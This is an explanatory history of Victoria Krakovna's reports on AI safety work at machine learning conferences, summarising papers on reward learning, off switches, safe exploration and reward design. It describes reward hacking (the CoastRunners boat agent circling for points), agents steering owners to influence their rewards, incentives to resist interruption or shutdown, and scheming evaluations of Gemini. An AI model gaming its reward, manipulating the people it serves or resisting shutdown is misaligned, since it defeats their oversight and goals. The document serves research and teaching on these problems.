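# Victoria Krakovna's Reports on AI Safety at Machine Learning Conferences, 2016 to 2019

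## Who wrote the reports, and where safety stood in machine learning before them

Between December 2016 and June 2019, Victoria Krakovna, a researcher at the AI company DeepMind, published three reports on AI safety work at machine learning conferences. Machine learning is the branch of AI in which a system learns its behaviour from data or experience instead of following rules a programmer wrote. AI safety research is the study of how to keep such systems from causing unintended harm. Two of the reports cover the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems, one of the field's leading meetings, abbreviated as NIPS until 2018 and NeurIPS since. The other covers a one-day workshop at the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR).

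In *AI Safety Highlights from NIPS 2016*, Krakovna (2016) highlighted papers from that December's conference in Barcelona that were relevant to long-term safety, meaning the problems researchers expect from systems much more capable than present ones. A report on NIPS 2017, held in Long Beach, California, followed. *ICLR Safe ML Workshop Report* (Krakovna, 2019) described the talks, panels and papers of a workshop in New Orleans on 6 May 2019. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit co-founded by Krakovna that works on large-scale risks from technology, published the 2016 and 2019 reports on its website. The 2016 report also appeared on the machine learning blog Approximately Correct, and the 2019 report on the blog Deep Safety.

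Krakovna seems not to have written up NeurIPS 2018, so the last two reports in the series are about a year and a half apart. Krakovna also wrote conference posts outside the series. *Machine Learning Security at ICLR 2017* (Krakovna, 2017) deals with adversarial examples, which are inputs altered so that a model gets them wrong. An earlier post, on NIPS 2015, shows where safety stood before the series began.

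Krakovna had a stake in much of what the reports describe. The title slide of Krakovna (2017), in *Highlights from Asilomar workshop on Beneficial AI*, lists both the institute and DeepMind as affiliations, and Krakovna co-organised the 2019 workshop. The 2016 report thanks Jan Leike and Zachary Lipton for comments on the draft, and each of them was an author of a paper on its list. None of this is improper, but the reports should be read as a participant's account of what they saw, heard about and thought worth passing on. They are not surveys with a stated search method and criteria for inclusion, so a paper's absence from the list is weak evidence of anything. A participant also knows things that the proceedings leave out, such as how full the room was and what the panellists argued about. The 2019 report, written by an organiser, also gives the make-up of the submissions, which outsiders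 do not normally see, as well as that of the accepted papers.

Krakovna now tests whether Google DeepMind's Gemini models scheme (covertly work against the people who oversee them). Lindner, Krakovna and Farquhar (2026) found misbehaviour in about 2 to 3 percent of runs in simulated coding and research jobs, and attributed much of it to overeagerness.

### How a machine learning conference works

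Machine learning researchers publish mostly at conferences, while most other scientists use journals. Authors submit full papers months ahead, reviewers score them, and a programme committee rejects most of them. The accepted papers make up the main conference. Each typically gets a poster, where its authors answer questions. A small share also get a spotlight, which is a talk of a few minutes, and a few get an oral, a longer talk to a full hall. The proceedings record these distinctions. The entry for *Inverse Reward Design* (2017), a paper on value alignment (making an AI system pursue what its users or designers actually want), is still labelled "Oral".

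Workshops run alongside or after the main programme, many at once, each with its own organisers. The NIPS (2016) workshop book lists separate teams for sessions on interpretable machine learning, deep reinforcement learning and adversarial training on the same Friday. Organisers choose the topic, invite speakers and ask for papers, which they review more lightly and quickly than the main conference does. ICLR's 2019 safety workshop, *SafeML2019*, set its paper deadline about ten weeks before the event. Workshops usually have no formal proceedings, and authors often use them to show unfinished work. They also help researchers in a small field meet each other. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge co-sponsored a safety workshop at NIPS 2016 with 29 papers. CSER's *Reliable Machine Learning in the Wild* gives two reasons for holding such events: they "embed safety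 in the wider field" and they give authors somewhere to publish.

NIPS also had symposia, longer sessions on subjects of wide interest. The machine learning researcher Neil Lawrence recalled in the blog post *Machine learning futures 1* (2016) that the conference had dropped them when it moved to Lake Tahoe. The 2015 committee brought them back because some large subjects, such as deep learning, risked crowding out everything else.

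So it matters a lot where a piece of safety work appeared. To accept a paper at the main conference, reviewers who may have had no interest in AI safety had to judge it better than most other submissions. Organisers who already cared about the topic chose the workshop papers. A symposium panel needed no results, only a subject that enough people wanted to hear debated.

### Reward functions, and learning them from behaviour

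Much of the work in the reports concerns reinforcement learning (RL), in which an agent learns by trial and error to collect as much numerical reward as possible. For example, someone who wants a household robot to make coffee might give it ten points when there is hot coffee in the cup and take away one point for every minute that passes. The rule for giving and taking away points is called the reward function. The robot tries different actions and learns to favor those that earned points.

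In symbols, at each step $t$ the agent is in a state $s_t$, takes an action $a_t$ and receives a reward $R(s_t, a_t)$. Training looks for a policy, a rule for choosing actions, that makes the expected total as large as possible:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t} \gamma^{t} R(s_t, a_t)\right]$$

The discount factor $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, makes early rewards count for more than late ones. Only $R$ in this expression contains information about what the owner wants. If a cat is asleep on the counter and $R$ has no term for cats, harming the cat doesn't lower the reward, so the robot will run into it if that saves a minute.

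Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) works backwards from behaviour to a reward function. If a robot watches its owner make coffee for a week, the algorithm looks for a reward function under which the owner's actions were the best available, or close to it. This spares the designer from writing the function by hand, but many reward functions fit the same behaviour. A function that rewards every action equally fits any behaviour, since no action is better than another. A week of observation may not show whether the owner wants caffeine or ten minutes alone in the kitchen. Krakovna's 2017 slides summarise a proposal by the researcher Owain Evans to adjust IRL for human biases, on the grounds that people often act inconsistently and fall short of their own aims.

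### NIPS 2015: safety as a panel debate

Almost 4,000 people attended NIPS in Montreal in December 2015, nearly twice as many as the year before, and the conference accepted about 400 papers. In *Highlights and impressions from NIPS conference on machine learning*, Krakovna (2015) described in some detail the talks and posters that stood out: robots that could screw on a bottle cap, a method for generating realistic images, a faster training algorithm, and a network that learns to read from and write to a memory. None of these was about safety, which she discussed almost entirely in her account of a symposium called Algorithms Among Us.

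The symposium grew out of researchers' discomfort with the public debate about AI risk. Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) had argued that machines far more intelligent than people could be catastrophic, Elon Musk had spoken of summoning a demon, and the press had picked up the idea. Lawrence recalled that it seemed ridiculous to the people building the systems. But at the NIPS 2014 banquet, a few of them agreed that if they stayed out of the argument, others would conduct it for them. Adrian Weller, Michael Osborne and Murray Shanahan then proposed the symposium, and the committee chose it as one of three. It was scheduled for six hours on the afternoon and evening of 10 December, according to NeurIPS's conference listing, *Algorithms Among Us*. The Future of Life Institute co-sponsored it, according to Conn (2015), in *NIPS Symposium 2015*, and Krakovna helped organise it.

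The programme in CSER's *Algorithms Among Us* lists three panels: one on near-term issues such as law, jobs and privacy, one on whether and when human-level AI might come, and one on what research to start now in case it does. Andrew Ng, then chief scientist at Baidu, was the best-known sceptic there. Ng had earlier compared worrying about general AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars, and in Montreal used Alpha Centauri instead. Ng argued that even the best forecasters cannot see more than five years ahead, so longer-term predictions are useless. Shanahan answered that someone who knows nothing about the world beyond five years cannot rule out general AI in twenty. Shanahan is right, but Ng could reply that nobody can prepare for everything they cannot rule out.

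Krakovna reported that Ng endorsed long-term safety research, saying that it was not his cup of tea but that someone should be doing it. *The AI Wars* (Conn, 2015) has a slightly vaguer direct quotation, in which Ng said he was glad that "other parts of society" were studying the ethical side of AI. His own worry was unemployment, which he called the biggest challenge.

Yann LeCun, who directed AI research at Facebook, also thought human-level AI was too distant to plan for. He compared progress toward it to crossing mountains in fog, with some peaks in view and an unknown number behind them. He objected to the frightening scenarios because he thought advanced AI would probably not resemble a human mind and would lack the drives that make people harm one another. He saw no reason to build in an instinct for self-preservation.

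Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, called AI safety "both overblown and underemphasized". The media exaggerated how close the danger was, and researchers gave too little thought to the hard problems underneath. Legg's case for starting early rested on the size of the possible change, which made it irresponsible to wait until the answers were needed. He also brought a list of research topics:

- goal-system stability, or keeping a system's aims fixed as it changes
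- interruptibility, or making sure that people can stop it
- containment, or running it where it cannot affect the outside world
- putting thought experiments like those in Bostrom's book into formal terms

The panellists' disagreement about interpretability was closer to current technical work. Interpretability, the effort to make a model's workings understandable to people, was Krakovna's research topic at the time. LeCun thought its main benefit was robustness, and that better transfer of learning between tasks would provide this without any loss of performance. Percy Liang of Stanford thought researchers owe the rest of the world an explanation of what their systems do. Cynthia Dwork of Microsoft wanted the term defined more clearly before anyone drew conclusions.

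Conn thought the speakers disagreed mostly about when to start on safety, and hardly at all about whether to. Both detailed accounts come from people at the institute that co-sponsored the event, who may have been inclined to hear agreement, but the quotations support this view fairly well. The sceptics lacked something they could work on. Legg's list named topics, but a student who wanted to begin on "goal-system stability" in 2015 would have struggled to say what experiment to run first.

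### "Concrete Problems in AI Safety"

Six months later a group from Google, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley set out to supply the experiments. Google announced their paper in June 2016 with a post, *Bringing Precision to the AI Safety Discussion*, in which Olah (2016) wrote that most earlier discussion had been "very hypothetical and speculative". The paper, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016), is about accidents, meaning unintended and harmful behaviour that comes from poor design. The group thought accidents could be discussed without bringing in superintelligence, which tended to make the discussion less precise. They divided the subject into five problems according to where the design goes wrong, and illustrated each with an imaginary office-cleaning robot.

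| Problem | Where the design goes wrong | The cleaning robot |
|---|---|---|
| Avoiding negative side effects | The objective leaves out things that matter | Knocks over a vase because that way is faster |
| Avoiding reward hacking | The objective has a loophole | Switches off its own vision so that it finds no mess |
| Scalable oversight | The right objective is too costly to check often | Cannot ask about every stray object, yet must not throw out a phone |
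| Safe exploration | Learning by trial allows disastrous trials | Puts a wet mop into an electrical outlet |
| Robustness to distributional shift | Real conditions differ from training | Uses office habits on a factory floor |

This partly answers LeCun's point about motives. The robot has no instinct for self-preservation and no wish to hurt anyone, but it breaks the vase because its objective covers only the mess.

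The section on side effects turns a general worry into a problem researchers can work on. A designer can subtract points for breaking a vase, but an office holds too many breakable things to list. The designer could instead penalise change in general, using the distance $d(s_i, s_0)$ between the room's present state and its starting state. But this gives the robot a reason to resist every change, including those other people make. A better version compares the room with how it would have looked had the robot done nothing. This avoids penalising changes that would have happened anyway, but "doing nothing" is hard to define, since a robot that suddenly goes limp while carrying a heavy box could cause damage. The penalty also depends on how the designer describes the room, since a spinning fan can count as constant or as always changing.

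Amodei and colleagues also considered penalising the robot for the influence it could have over its surroundings, whether or not it uses that influence. A standard measure of this is empowerment, the greatest amount of information that an agent's choice of actions can carry about the future state of the world. But an agent whose only choice is whether to press a button that cuts the power to a million homes has just one bit of empowerment, because it has only two options. Penalising empowerment might also lead the robot to smash the vase now, to remove the option of smashing it later.

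"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" offers none of these ideas as a solution, but it gives a reason why each one fails, which researchers can start from. Safe exploration and distributional shift already had a sizeable literature. Side effects and reward hacking had much less, and the paper calls its own suggestions for them preliminary. Some of what Legg had asked for is missing from the five problems. Containment and goal-system stability are not among them, and shutting a system down is mentioned only briefly, under side effects, as an interesting problem in its own right. The paper predicts that the five problems will matter more as systems grow more capable. Whether a remedy that works on a cleaning robot would also work on a far more capable system remained an open question.

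Krakovna took to the paper quickly. The Future of Life Institute's October 2016 post *OpenAI unconference on machine learning* recommends it to anyone who wants a detailed overview of technical safety research. The first of the three reports, from that December, uses the paper's terms. "Safe Exploration" is one of the report's two headings, and Krakovna introduces a paper on learning from limited human feedback as work on scalable oversight.

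## NIPS 2016: a short list of papers, most of them on learning rewards from people

Almost 6,000 people attended NIPS in Barcelona in December 2016, about 50% more than in Montreal the year before. Krakovna's report, dated 28 December, begins with two announcements from the start of the conference. DeepMind had released DeepMind Lab and OpenAI had released Universe, both free collections of simulated environments for training and testing general-purpose agents. Krakovna thought these environments would also help researchers test the safety of learning algorithms. OpenAI had already used Universe to demonstrate reward hacking.

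The demonstration used CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game. Players are supposed to finish the course ahead of the other boats, but the game awards points for hitting targets and none for progress along the course. OpenAI trained an agent to maximise the score. The agent found a lagoon where it could turn in circles and hit the same three targets each time they reappeared. Its boat caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, but the agent still scored about 20 percent more than human players did on average. The agent was real and anyone could watch a video of its boat, unlike the imaginary cleaning robot in "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" that switches off its own vision.

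Most of the report is a list of six papers that Krakovna considered relevant to long-term safety. Four come under the heading "Inverse Reinforcement Learning":

- *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016), main conference
- *Generalizing Skills with Semi-Supervised Reinforcement Learning* (Finn, Yu and colleagues, 2016), Deep Reinforcement Learning workshop
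- *Towards Interactive Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, by Stuart Armstrong and Jan Leike, Reliable Machine Learning in the Wild workshop
- *Should Robots Have Off Switches?*, a poster by Smitha Milli, Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Stuart Russell, at the same workshop

Two come under "Safe Exploration":

- *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause, 2016), main conference
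- *Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear* (Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues, 2016), Reliable Machine Learning in the Wild workshop

### Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues saw two problems with using IRL to align a robot with its owner. First, a robot that adopted its owner's reward function would, after watching her get coffee every morning, try to get coffee for itself. Designers can fix this by giving the robot the permanent goal of maximising the owner's reward. The second problem, IRL's assumption that the person is simply doing the task as well as possible, is harder to deal with. Someone who just makes coffee efficiently teaches the robot less than someone who also shows it where to find more coffee and what to do about a pot left too long on the hotplate.

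They therefore modelled the situation as a game between a human and a robot who receive the same reward. Formally, a cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL) game is

$$M = \langle S, \{A^H, A^R\}, T, \{\Theta, R\}, P_0, \gamma \rangle$$

Here $S$ is the set of states of the world, $A^H$ and $A^R$ are the actions available to the human and the robot, and $T$ gives the probability of each next state. The reward function $R$ depends on a parameter $\theta$, from the set $\Theta$, that describes what the human cares about. $P_0$ is a probability distribution over the starting state and $\theta$, and $\gamma$ is the discount factor. The human and the robot both know $P_0$, but only the human sees $\theta$. At each step both act, see what the other did and receive $R(s, a^H, a^R; \theta)$. As in ordinary RL, the best pair of policies maximises the expected discounted sum of rewards.

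Both players get more reward when the robot has a better idea of $\theta$, so the human has a reason to teach and the robot has a reason to learn, even though teaching isn't part of the rules.

Games in which two players hold private information are usually very hard to solve. In CIRL the only private information is $\theta$, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that this reduces the game to a problem for a single decision-maker. It also means the robot can act optimally without remembering the whole history, using only the current state and its current probabilities for the different values of $\theta$.

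An example with office supplies shows why a good demonstration can differ from the best way of doing the task. A paperclip is worth $\theta$ to the human and a staple is worth $1 - \theta$, and the robot starts out treating every $\theta$ between 0 and 1 as equally likely. The human makes two items while the robot watches. The robot then makes either 90 of one item or 50 of each.

Suppose $\theta$ is 0.49, so that staples are worth slightly more than paperclips. An expert who ignores the robot makes two staples, worth 1.02. The robot can conclude only that $\theta$ is below 0.5, so it acts on the average of that range, 0.25, and makes 90 staples, worth 45.9. If the human makes one of each instead, she gives up 0.02, but the robot infers that she values them about equally and makes 50 of each, worth 50. In general, the human's and robot's items are worth a total of $92(1-\theta)$ if she demonstrates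 with two staples, $92\theta$ with two paperclips, and 51 with one of each. The mixed demonstration is therefore best whenever $\theta$ is between 41/92 and 51/92, or roughly 0.45 and 0.55, although an expert who ignores the robot would choose it only at exactly 0.5.

The paper's experiment applied this to navigation on a grid where some areas carried more reward than others. A program played the human, either as an expert or as a teacher. In the first half of each game, the program steered the robot, and an IRL algorithm estimated the reward function from the route. In the second half, the robot started from a random place and steered itself. In the paper's illustration, the expert goes straight to the best spot and stays there, so the robot learns where that is and little else. The teacher visits both of the good areas. Across 500 randomly chosen reward functions, the robot did better with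 the teacher than with the expert on all three of the paper's measures, including the reward it lost by not knowing $\theta$. Teaching worked best when the robot assumed that the human was slightly imprecise, because if it assumed perfection, too many reward functions predicted the same route.

The simulated teacher knew how the robot would interpret its route, but real users may not. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledged that the two sides would have to arrive at matching strategies, and left this for future work. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018), a DeepMind paper, raises the more basic objection that designers must now specify a prior over reward functions instead of a reward function. It adds that in an efficient solution to the game, the human could simply send $\theta$ to the robot in code, and the robot could then run ordinary RL. People can't do that because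 they have no $\theta$ to look up, which is a large part of why value alignment is hard.

Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018), in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, found a way to solve such games with exponentially less computation and relaxed the assumption that the human is rational. The idea then continued under the name "assistance games", which AXRP (2021), a podcast on AI safety research, used in an interview with Hadfield-Menell about CIRL and related papers.

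### Missing rewards, manipulation and off switches

Finn and colleagues studied robots that can measure their reward only in some places, such as a laboratory full of sensors. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" and the researcher Paul Christiano had both proposed this problem, called semi-supervised RL, earlier in 2016. The robot first learns the task where it can measure the reward. It then treats its own successful runs as expert demonstrations, and an IRL-like algorithm uses them to infer a reward function for new settings. On four simulated tasks, including reaching for a target and jumping a wall, the method succeeded 79 to 98 percent of the time, compared with 56 to 75 percent for policies trained only where the reward was available. The feedback in these tests came from a formula in the simulator, although Krakovna described the work as learning from limited human feedback. The method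 assumes that the new settings come from the same distribution as the old ones.

Armstrong and Leike's paper concerns an agent that learns its reward function while trying to maximise it, which may give the agent an incentive to influence what it learns. For example, a household robot that earns reward for whichever job its owner turns out to want does better by steering her towards the easy one. Krakovna reported that the paper discusses ways to reduce this incentive. Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020) later showed that agents of this kind may also refuse to learn, or choose actions that are worse under every reward function they consider possible. Armstrong (2017), in *When the AI closes a door, it opens a window*, described a manipulation problem for methods like CIRL, which assume that the human has access to a true reward function.

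The off-switch poster builds on a variant of CIRL from *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016). A robot has a plan whose value to the human, $U$, is uncertain. It can carry out the plan, switch itself off, or propose the plan and wait, which gives the human a chance to switch it off. A rational human allows the plan only when $U$ is positive, so waiting is never worse than the alternatives:

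$$\mathbb{E}[\max(U, 0)] \ge \max(\mathbb{E}[U], 0)$$

Suppose the robot gives the plan an 80 percent chance of being worth 10 and a 20 percent chance of being worth −20. Acting at once has an expected value of 4, switching off has a value of 0, and waiting has an expected value of 8. But waiting gains nothing if the robot is certain of $U$, and it can do harm if the human makes mistakes. *The Off-Switch Game* gives the example of a toddler riding to preschool in an autonomous car, where the car should not offer its passenger an off switch.

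Krakovna writes that the poster examined adverse effects of giving agents an incentive to comply. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017), a fuller paper, followed within months. It found that a robot with a perfect model of human preferences can always do better for people than one that follows every order. A robot obeys too little if its model leaves out something people care about, and obeys more if its model includes irrelevant features. The paper therefore recommended giving robots the more complex model, so that they err toward obedience.

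Later papers draw on this line of work. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the results to any pattern of robot uncertainty and human error. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) proves that if the human is not fully rational, a robot will leave its off switch alone only if it is uncertain. *When Robots Say No* (2025), a benchmark for robots that refuse orders, cites the obedience paper.

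### SafeMDP

Turchetta and colleagues wanted an agent to explore unknown surroundings without ever making a dangerous move. Their algorithm, SafeMDP, is designed to map everywhere the agent can safely go, not to maximise reward, though Krakovna called it a reinforcement learning algorithm. Each state $s$ has an unknown safety value $r(s)$, which the agent can measure with some error when it gets there. The agent must never enter a state whose safety value is below a threshold $h$. It knows where each action leads and starts from a few states known to be safe.

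It judges the states it has not visited with a Gaussian process, a statistical model of an unknown function that assumes similar values at nearby points. After some measurements the model supplies an estimate $\mu(s)$ and a standard deviation $\sigma(s)$ for every state. The uncertainty is small near the measurements and grows with distance. SafeMDP turns these into a range that very probably contains the true value:

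$$\mu_{t-1}(s) \pm \sqrt{\beta_t}\,\sigma_{t-1}(s)$$

A larger $\beta_t$ makes the range wider and the agent more cautious. If $l_t(s')$ is the lowest plausible value at a state $s'$ that is already in the safe set, the algorithm certifies another state $s$ when

$$l_t(s') - L\,d(s, s') \ge h$$

where $d$ is the distance between the two states and $L$ is the fastest rate at which safety can change with distance. In other words, $s$ must pass even if $s'$ is as bad as the data allow and conditions worsen as fast as possible on the way.

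This is not enough, because an agent can enter a safe state and have no safe way out. For example, a rover may be safe on the floor of a crater but unable to climb the sides. SafeMDP therefore enters a state only if it can get there from its present safe set and return through certified states. Among the states that might help enlarge the safe set, it measures the one it is least certain about. Turchetta and colleagues proved that, with high probability, the agent never makes an unsafe move and eventually explores everything it can safely reach, up to a chosen accuracy.

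They tested SafeMDP in simulation, on a height map of a 120 by 70 metre area of Mars. The rover could climb slopes of up to 30 degrees, and they set the safety limit at 25. The area had a hill too steep to climb in one corner and a crater with no way out in another. In 525 rounds of measurement, SafeMDP explored over 80 percent of the safely reachable area. When they removed the return requirement, the rover soon got stuck. Without the safety threshold, it drove over the crater's edge and tried an unsafe move. A rover exploring at random also tried an unsafe move. A version that always measured the most uncertain safe point, even if this could not enlarge the safe set, stayed safe but explored little of the area.

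The proof does not quite cover this test, because Turchetta and colleagues used a smaller, fixed $\beta$ than their theorem requires. The theoretical value makes the rover very cautious. They also had to tune the Gaussian process to get both safety and good coverage. The method needs a safety quantity that someone can measure and that changes smoothly, as the height of the ground mostly does. It is harder to say what that quantity would be for an office robot near a vase. The method has had many successors. *Safely Learning Controlled Stochastic Dynamics* (2025) cites it alongside later work on larger and non-linear systems, some of it by Turchetta and Krause.

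### Intrinsic fear

Lipton and colleagues asked for much less prior knowledge, because someone only has to recognise a catastrophe after it happens. They were worried about agents that repeat catastrophes they had already learned to avoid. A deep Q-network (DQN) is a neural network that estimates $Q(s, a)$, the total future reward from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and acting well afterwards. It typically learns from a store of recent experience. As the agent gets better at avoiding accidents, they disappear from the store, and the network's estimates for the states that led to them begin to drift. Eventually the agent has another accident and has to learn to avoid them again. They named this problem after Sisyphus, who in Greek myth had to push the same boulder uphill forever. A large penalty for accidents doesn't solve it, since the penalty disappears from the store along with the accident.

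They added a second network, the fear model $F(s)$, which estimates the probability that a state will lead to catastrophe within a set number of steps. After each accident the program saves the states just before it in a separate danger store. It trains $F$ on equal numbers of dangerous and safe states, so danger always makes up half of the training data, however rare accidents become. The fear model's output then lowers the target towards which the DQN adjusts its estimate:

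$$y_t = r_t + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s_{t+1}, a') - \lambda F(s_{t+1})$$

Without the last term, this is the ordinary DQN target. The number $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. Lipton and colleagues proved that if $F$ is accurate and the best policy enters danger states with probability at most $\epsilon$, the penalty lowers average reward by at most $\lambda\epsilon$.

In the March 2018 version of the paper, they tested this on two simple problems and three Atari games. In a game they designed, a player earns more for standing higher on a hill but dies if it steps off the top. An ordinary DQN quickly learned to stay away from the edge, but after more training it moved right every time and fell off. With the fear model, the agents stopped dying within 14 runs. In another task, balancing a pole on a cart, some runs went badly when the fear model looked only five steps ahead, because by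 then it was too late to keep the pole from falling. Looking 20 steps ahead worked better.

In the Atari experiments, which counted each lost life as a catastrophe, the fear model raised the score in all three games but had mixed results on safety. It reduced deaths in *Asteroids*, but in *Seaquest* the agent died about as often as before. Lipton and colleagues suspected that the *Seaquest* agent was trading lives for points, which can happen because enough reward can outweigh the fear term.

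The method also cannot prevent the first accident. Lipton and colleagues described a hypothetical self-driving car that had to hit a few pedestrians periodically to remember not to. With intrinsic fear, the car would still have to hit the first ones, unless its designers could simulate those accidents. Researchers have kept looking for useful forms of fear, as in *Avoiding Death through Fear Intrinsic Conditioning* (2025).

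### The workshop, and what Krakovna found missing

Half of Krakovna's list came from Reliable Machine Learning in the Wild, the one-day, 29-paper workshop that CSER co-sponsored. CSER lists the organisers as Jacob Steinhardt and Percy Liang of Stanford, Dylan Hadfield-Menell of Berkeley, Adrian Weller of Cambridge and David Duvenaud of Toronto. Steinhardt also co-wrote "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", and Weller had helped propose the 2015 symposium, where Liang spoke. Steinhardt's call for papers (*CfP*, 2016) set a deadline of 1 November, less than six weeks before the event.

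CSER describes all 29 papers as AI safety, but the NIPS workshop book describes the workshop as "reliability engineering for machine learning systems". The topics it lists include when a system that has worked in the past will keep working, and how people can monitor systems too large or fast for them to follow. There were talks on adversarial examples, exploitable bugs in machine learning software and collision avoidance for aircraft. Anca Dragan, a co-author of the CIRL paper, spoke on "Learning Reliable Objectives". A researcher with no interest in superintelligence could have attended all day without feeling out of place, so the workshop was probably a good place to introduce work on off switches and reward manipulation. Krakovna put the conference's law symposium and interpretability workshop under near-term safety, and noted that this workshop "also covered long-term problems".

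The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies long-term AI risk, recommended the list to its newsletter readers. Krakovna considered IRL promising but wanted NIPS to offer more varied safety material the following year. Three of the four IRL papers on her list came from Berkeley.

For contrast, she named two papers from that summer's Conference on Uncertainty in Artificial Intelligence (UAI). *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem*, by Leike, Jessica Taylor and Benya Fallenstein, is about agents that learn to predict one another. Each agent needs a set of hypotheses that includes the others' true behaviour, but that behaviour depends on the others' own predictions. The paper constructs a set of hypotheses large enough to include such agents.

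*Safely Interruptible Agents*, by Laurent Orseau of DeepMind and Armstrong, addresses shutdown without having the agent learn human preferences. In its main example, a robot gets more reward for carrying boxes in from outside than for sorting them indoors. When it rains, someone has to switch the robot off and bring it in, so it loses reward and may learn to stay indoors even though the outdoor job matters more. Orseau and Armstrong looked for learning rules under which interruptions don't distort what the agent learns. They proved that Q-learning, the method DQNs build on, already has this property under certain conditions, and that another common algorithm, Sarsa, has it after a small change. Their agent has no reason to resist interruption because it learns to act as if no one will interrupt it again, whereas the robot in the off-switch game accepts shutdown because the human's decision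 is evidence about her preferences.

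## NIPS 2017: alignment papers on the main stage and a workshop of their own

NIPS grew again in December 2017, when more than 8,000 people came to Long Beach. Krakovna began the conference report by saying that near-term safety work had become mainstream and that long-term safety was "slowly going mainstream", a line MIRI quoted in its newsletter. For near-term safety, Krakovna pointed to Kate Crawford's keynote on fairness, the workshops on machine learning security and a debate about interpretability. Long-term safety had several oral and spotlight talks and a workshop called Aligned AI.

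Other attendees' accounts support the near-term half. David Abel, a reinforcement learning researcher then at Brown University, had not been asked to look for safety work, but his write-up, *NeurIPS 2017* (Abel, 2017), lists Crawford's talk as one of five highlights. Crawford said the Trump administration wanted a system to screen people at the border by their inferred potential for crime, and urged researchers to think about what they build. Another attendee, in *My NIPS write up*, described how excited people were about the interpretability debate and the "celebrities" on its stage.

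There is less evidence for the long-term half. Abel had the impression that AI safety research was "starting to mix with the broader machine learning community". He welcomed this, because many researchers had long cared about the same problems under other names. But his remaining highlights were a talk on energy, two on the rigour and reproducibility of experiments, and a workshop on hierarchical reinforcement learning. NeurIPS's *Downloads 2017* (2017) lists 768 events, and the four alignment papers discussed below make up about half a percent of them. "Slowly going mainstream" is fair if it means that reviewers had begun to accept such work, but most of the 8,000 attendees could have missed it entirely.

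### Inverse reward design

One of the four papers, *Inverse Reward Design*, was presented as an oral. Its authors were Smitha Milli and the four researchers behind CIRL, three of whom had written "Should Robots be Obedient?" with her. They observed that a designer writes a reward function with certain situations in mind and checks that it works in those. A robot that later meets a new situation should therefore treat the function as evidence about what the designer wanted, and take into account which situations the designer had considered.

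In their example, an engineer named Alice builds a robot to cross dirt and grass to a target. She rewards it for arriving quickly and for keeping off the grass. She never thinks about lava because there is none where she tests the robot, but someone then deploys it in a place that has lava.

The model describes each route $\xi$ by a list of features $\phi(\xi)$, such as the number of grass squares it crosses. A reward function is a list of weights on those features. Alice writes down the proxy weights $\tilde w$, while her true weights are $w^*$. The group assumed that she is more likely to choose a proxy if it produces good behaviour, by her true standards, in the training environment $\tilde M$:

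$$P(\tilde w \mid w^*, \tilde M) \propto \exp\left(\beta\, w^{*\top}\tilde\phi\right)$$

Here $\tilde\phi$ is the average feature count of the routes the robot would take in $\tilde M$ if it followed $\tilde w$. A larger $\beta$ means a more reliable designer. Bayes' rule then turns this around, giving the probability that some candidate $w$ is the true reward:

$$P(w^* = w \mid \tilde w, \tilde M) \propto \frac{\exp\left(\beta\, w^{\top}\tilde\phi\right)}{\tilde Z(w)}\,P(w)$$

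$P(w)$ is the robot's prior belief. The term $\tilde Z(w)$ adds up the same exponential over all the proxies Alice could have written, so that a candidate doesn't become more probable just because it rates every possible behaviour highly. Calculating this sum takes a lot of computation, since each proxy requires solving a separate planning problem. The group tried two approximations. The first samples a limited number of proxies. In the second, the robot works out how it would behave in training, treats that behaviour as if Alice had demonstrated it $\beta$ times, and runs ordinary IRL on those demonstrations.

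The lava case follows from these formulas. Suppose reaching the target adds 20 points and each step subtracts 1. Alice's proxy gives lava a weight of 0. The robot considers three candidates for her true reward, which differ only in the weight they give lava: −10, 0 or 10. No training route touches lava, so the lava entry of $\tilde\phi$ is zero and all three candidates fit Alice's choice equally well. If they were equally likely before, they still are. The robot now has to choose between a six-step route over one square of lava and a ten-step detour.

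| True weight on lava | Short route | Detour |
|---|---|---|
| −10 | 4 | 10 |
| 0 | 14 | 10 |
| 10 | 24 | 10 |

A robot that takes the proxy literally uses the middle row and drives into the lava. But so does a robot that averages over the rows, because the short route is worth 14 on average. Uncertainty about the reward doesn't protect the robot unless it also plans cautiously. The group therefore had it choose the route with the best worst case:

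$$\xi^* = \arg\max_{\xi}\; \min_{w \in \{w_i\}} w^{\top}\phi(\xi)$$

where the $w_i$ are samples from its beliefs. The worst case is 4 for the short route and 10 for the detour, so the robot goes around.

The robot avoided lava much more reliably when it assumed the worst case separately at each step instead of once for the whole route. The whole-route method required a single sampled reward function to be pessimistic about every kind of terrain at once. Worst-case planning also needs a reference point, because adding a constant to a feature can change which route looks safest. The average features of the training environment worked best, probably because the test maps were so similar to the training maps.

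The group tested the method on small grid maps and counted how often the robot entered lava. The training maps were 70 percent dirt and 30 percent grass, and the test maps had 5 percent lava. In a second test, on reward hacking, the robot had two sensors that agreed about all the terrain in training. In the new environment, one sensor registered some squares as the target while the other registered them as grass. The cautious robot went to a target that both sensors registered, while the literal one could go to the misleading squares.

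Both tests gave the robot a ready-made way to tell lava from other terrain. In harder versions, it had only 50 numbers describing each square. When Alice's proxy was a formula fitted directly to those numbers, the cautious robot avoided lava about as well as before. It did worse when the proxy relied on a classifier that labelled each square as dirt, grass or target. The classifier had no label for lava, so it sometimes labelled a lava square as the target, and every method struggled.

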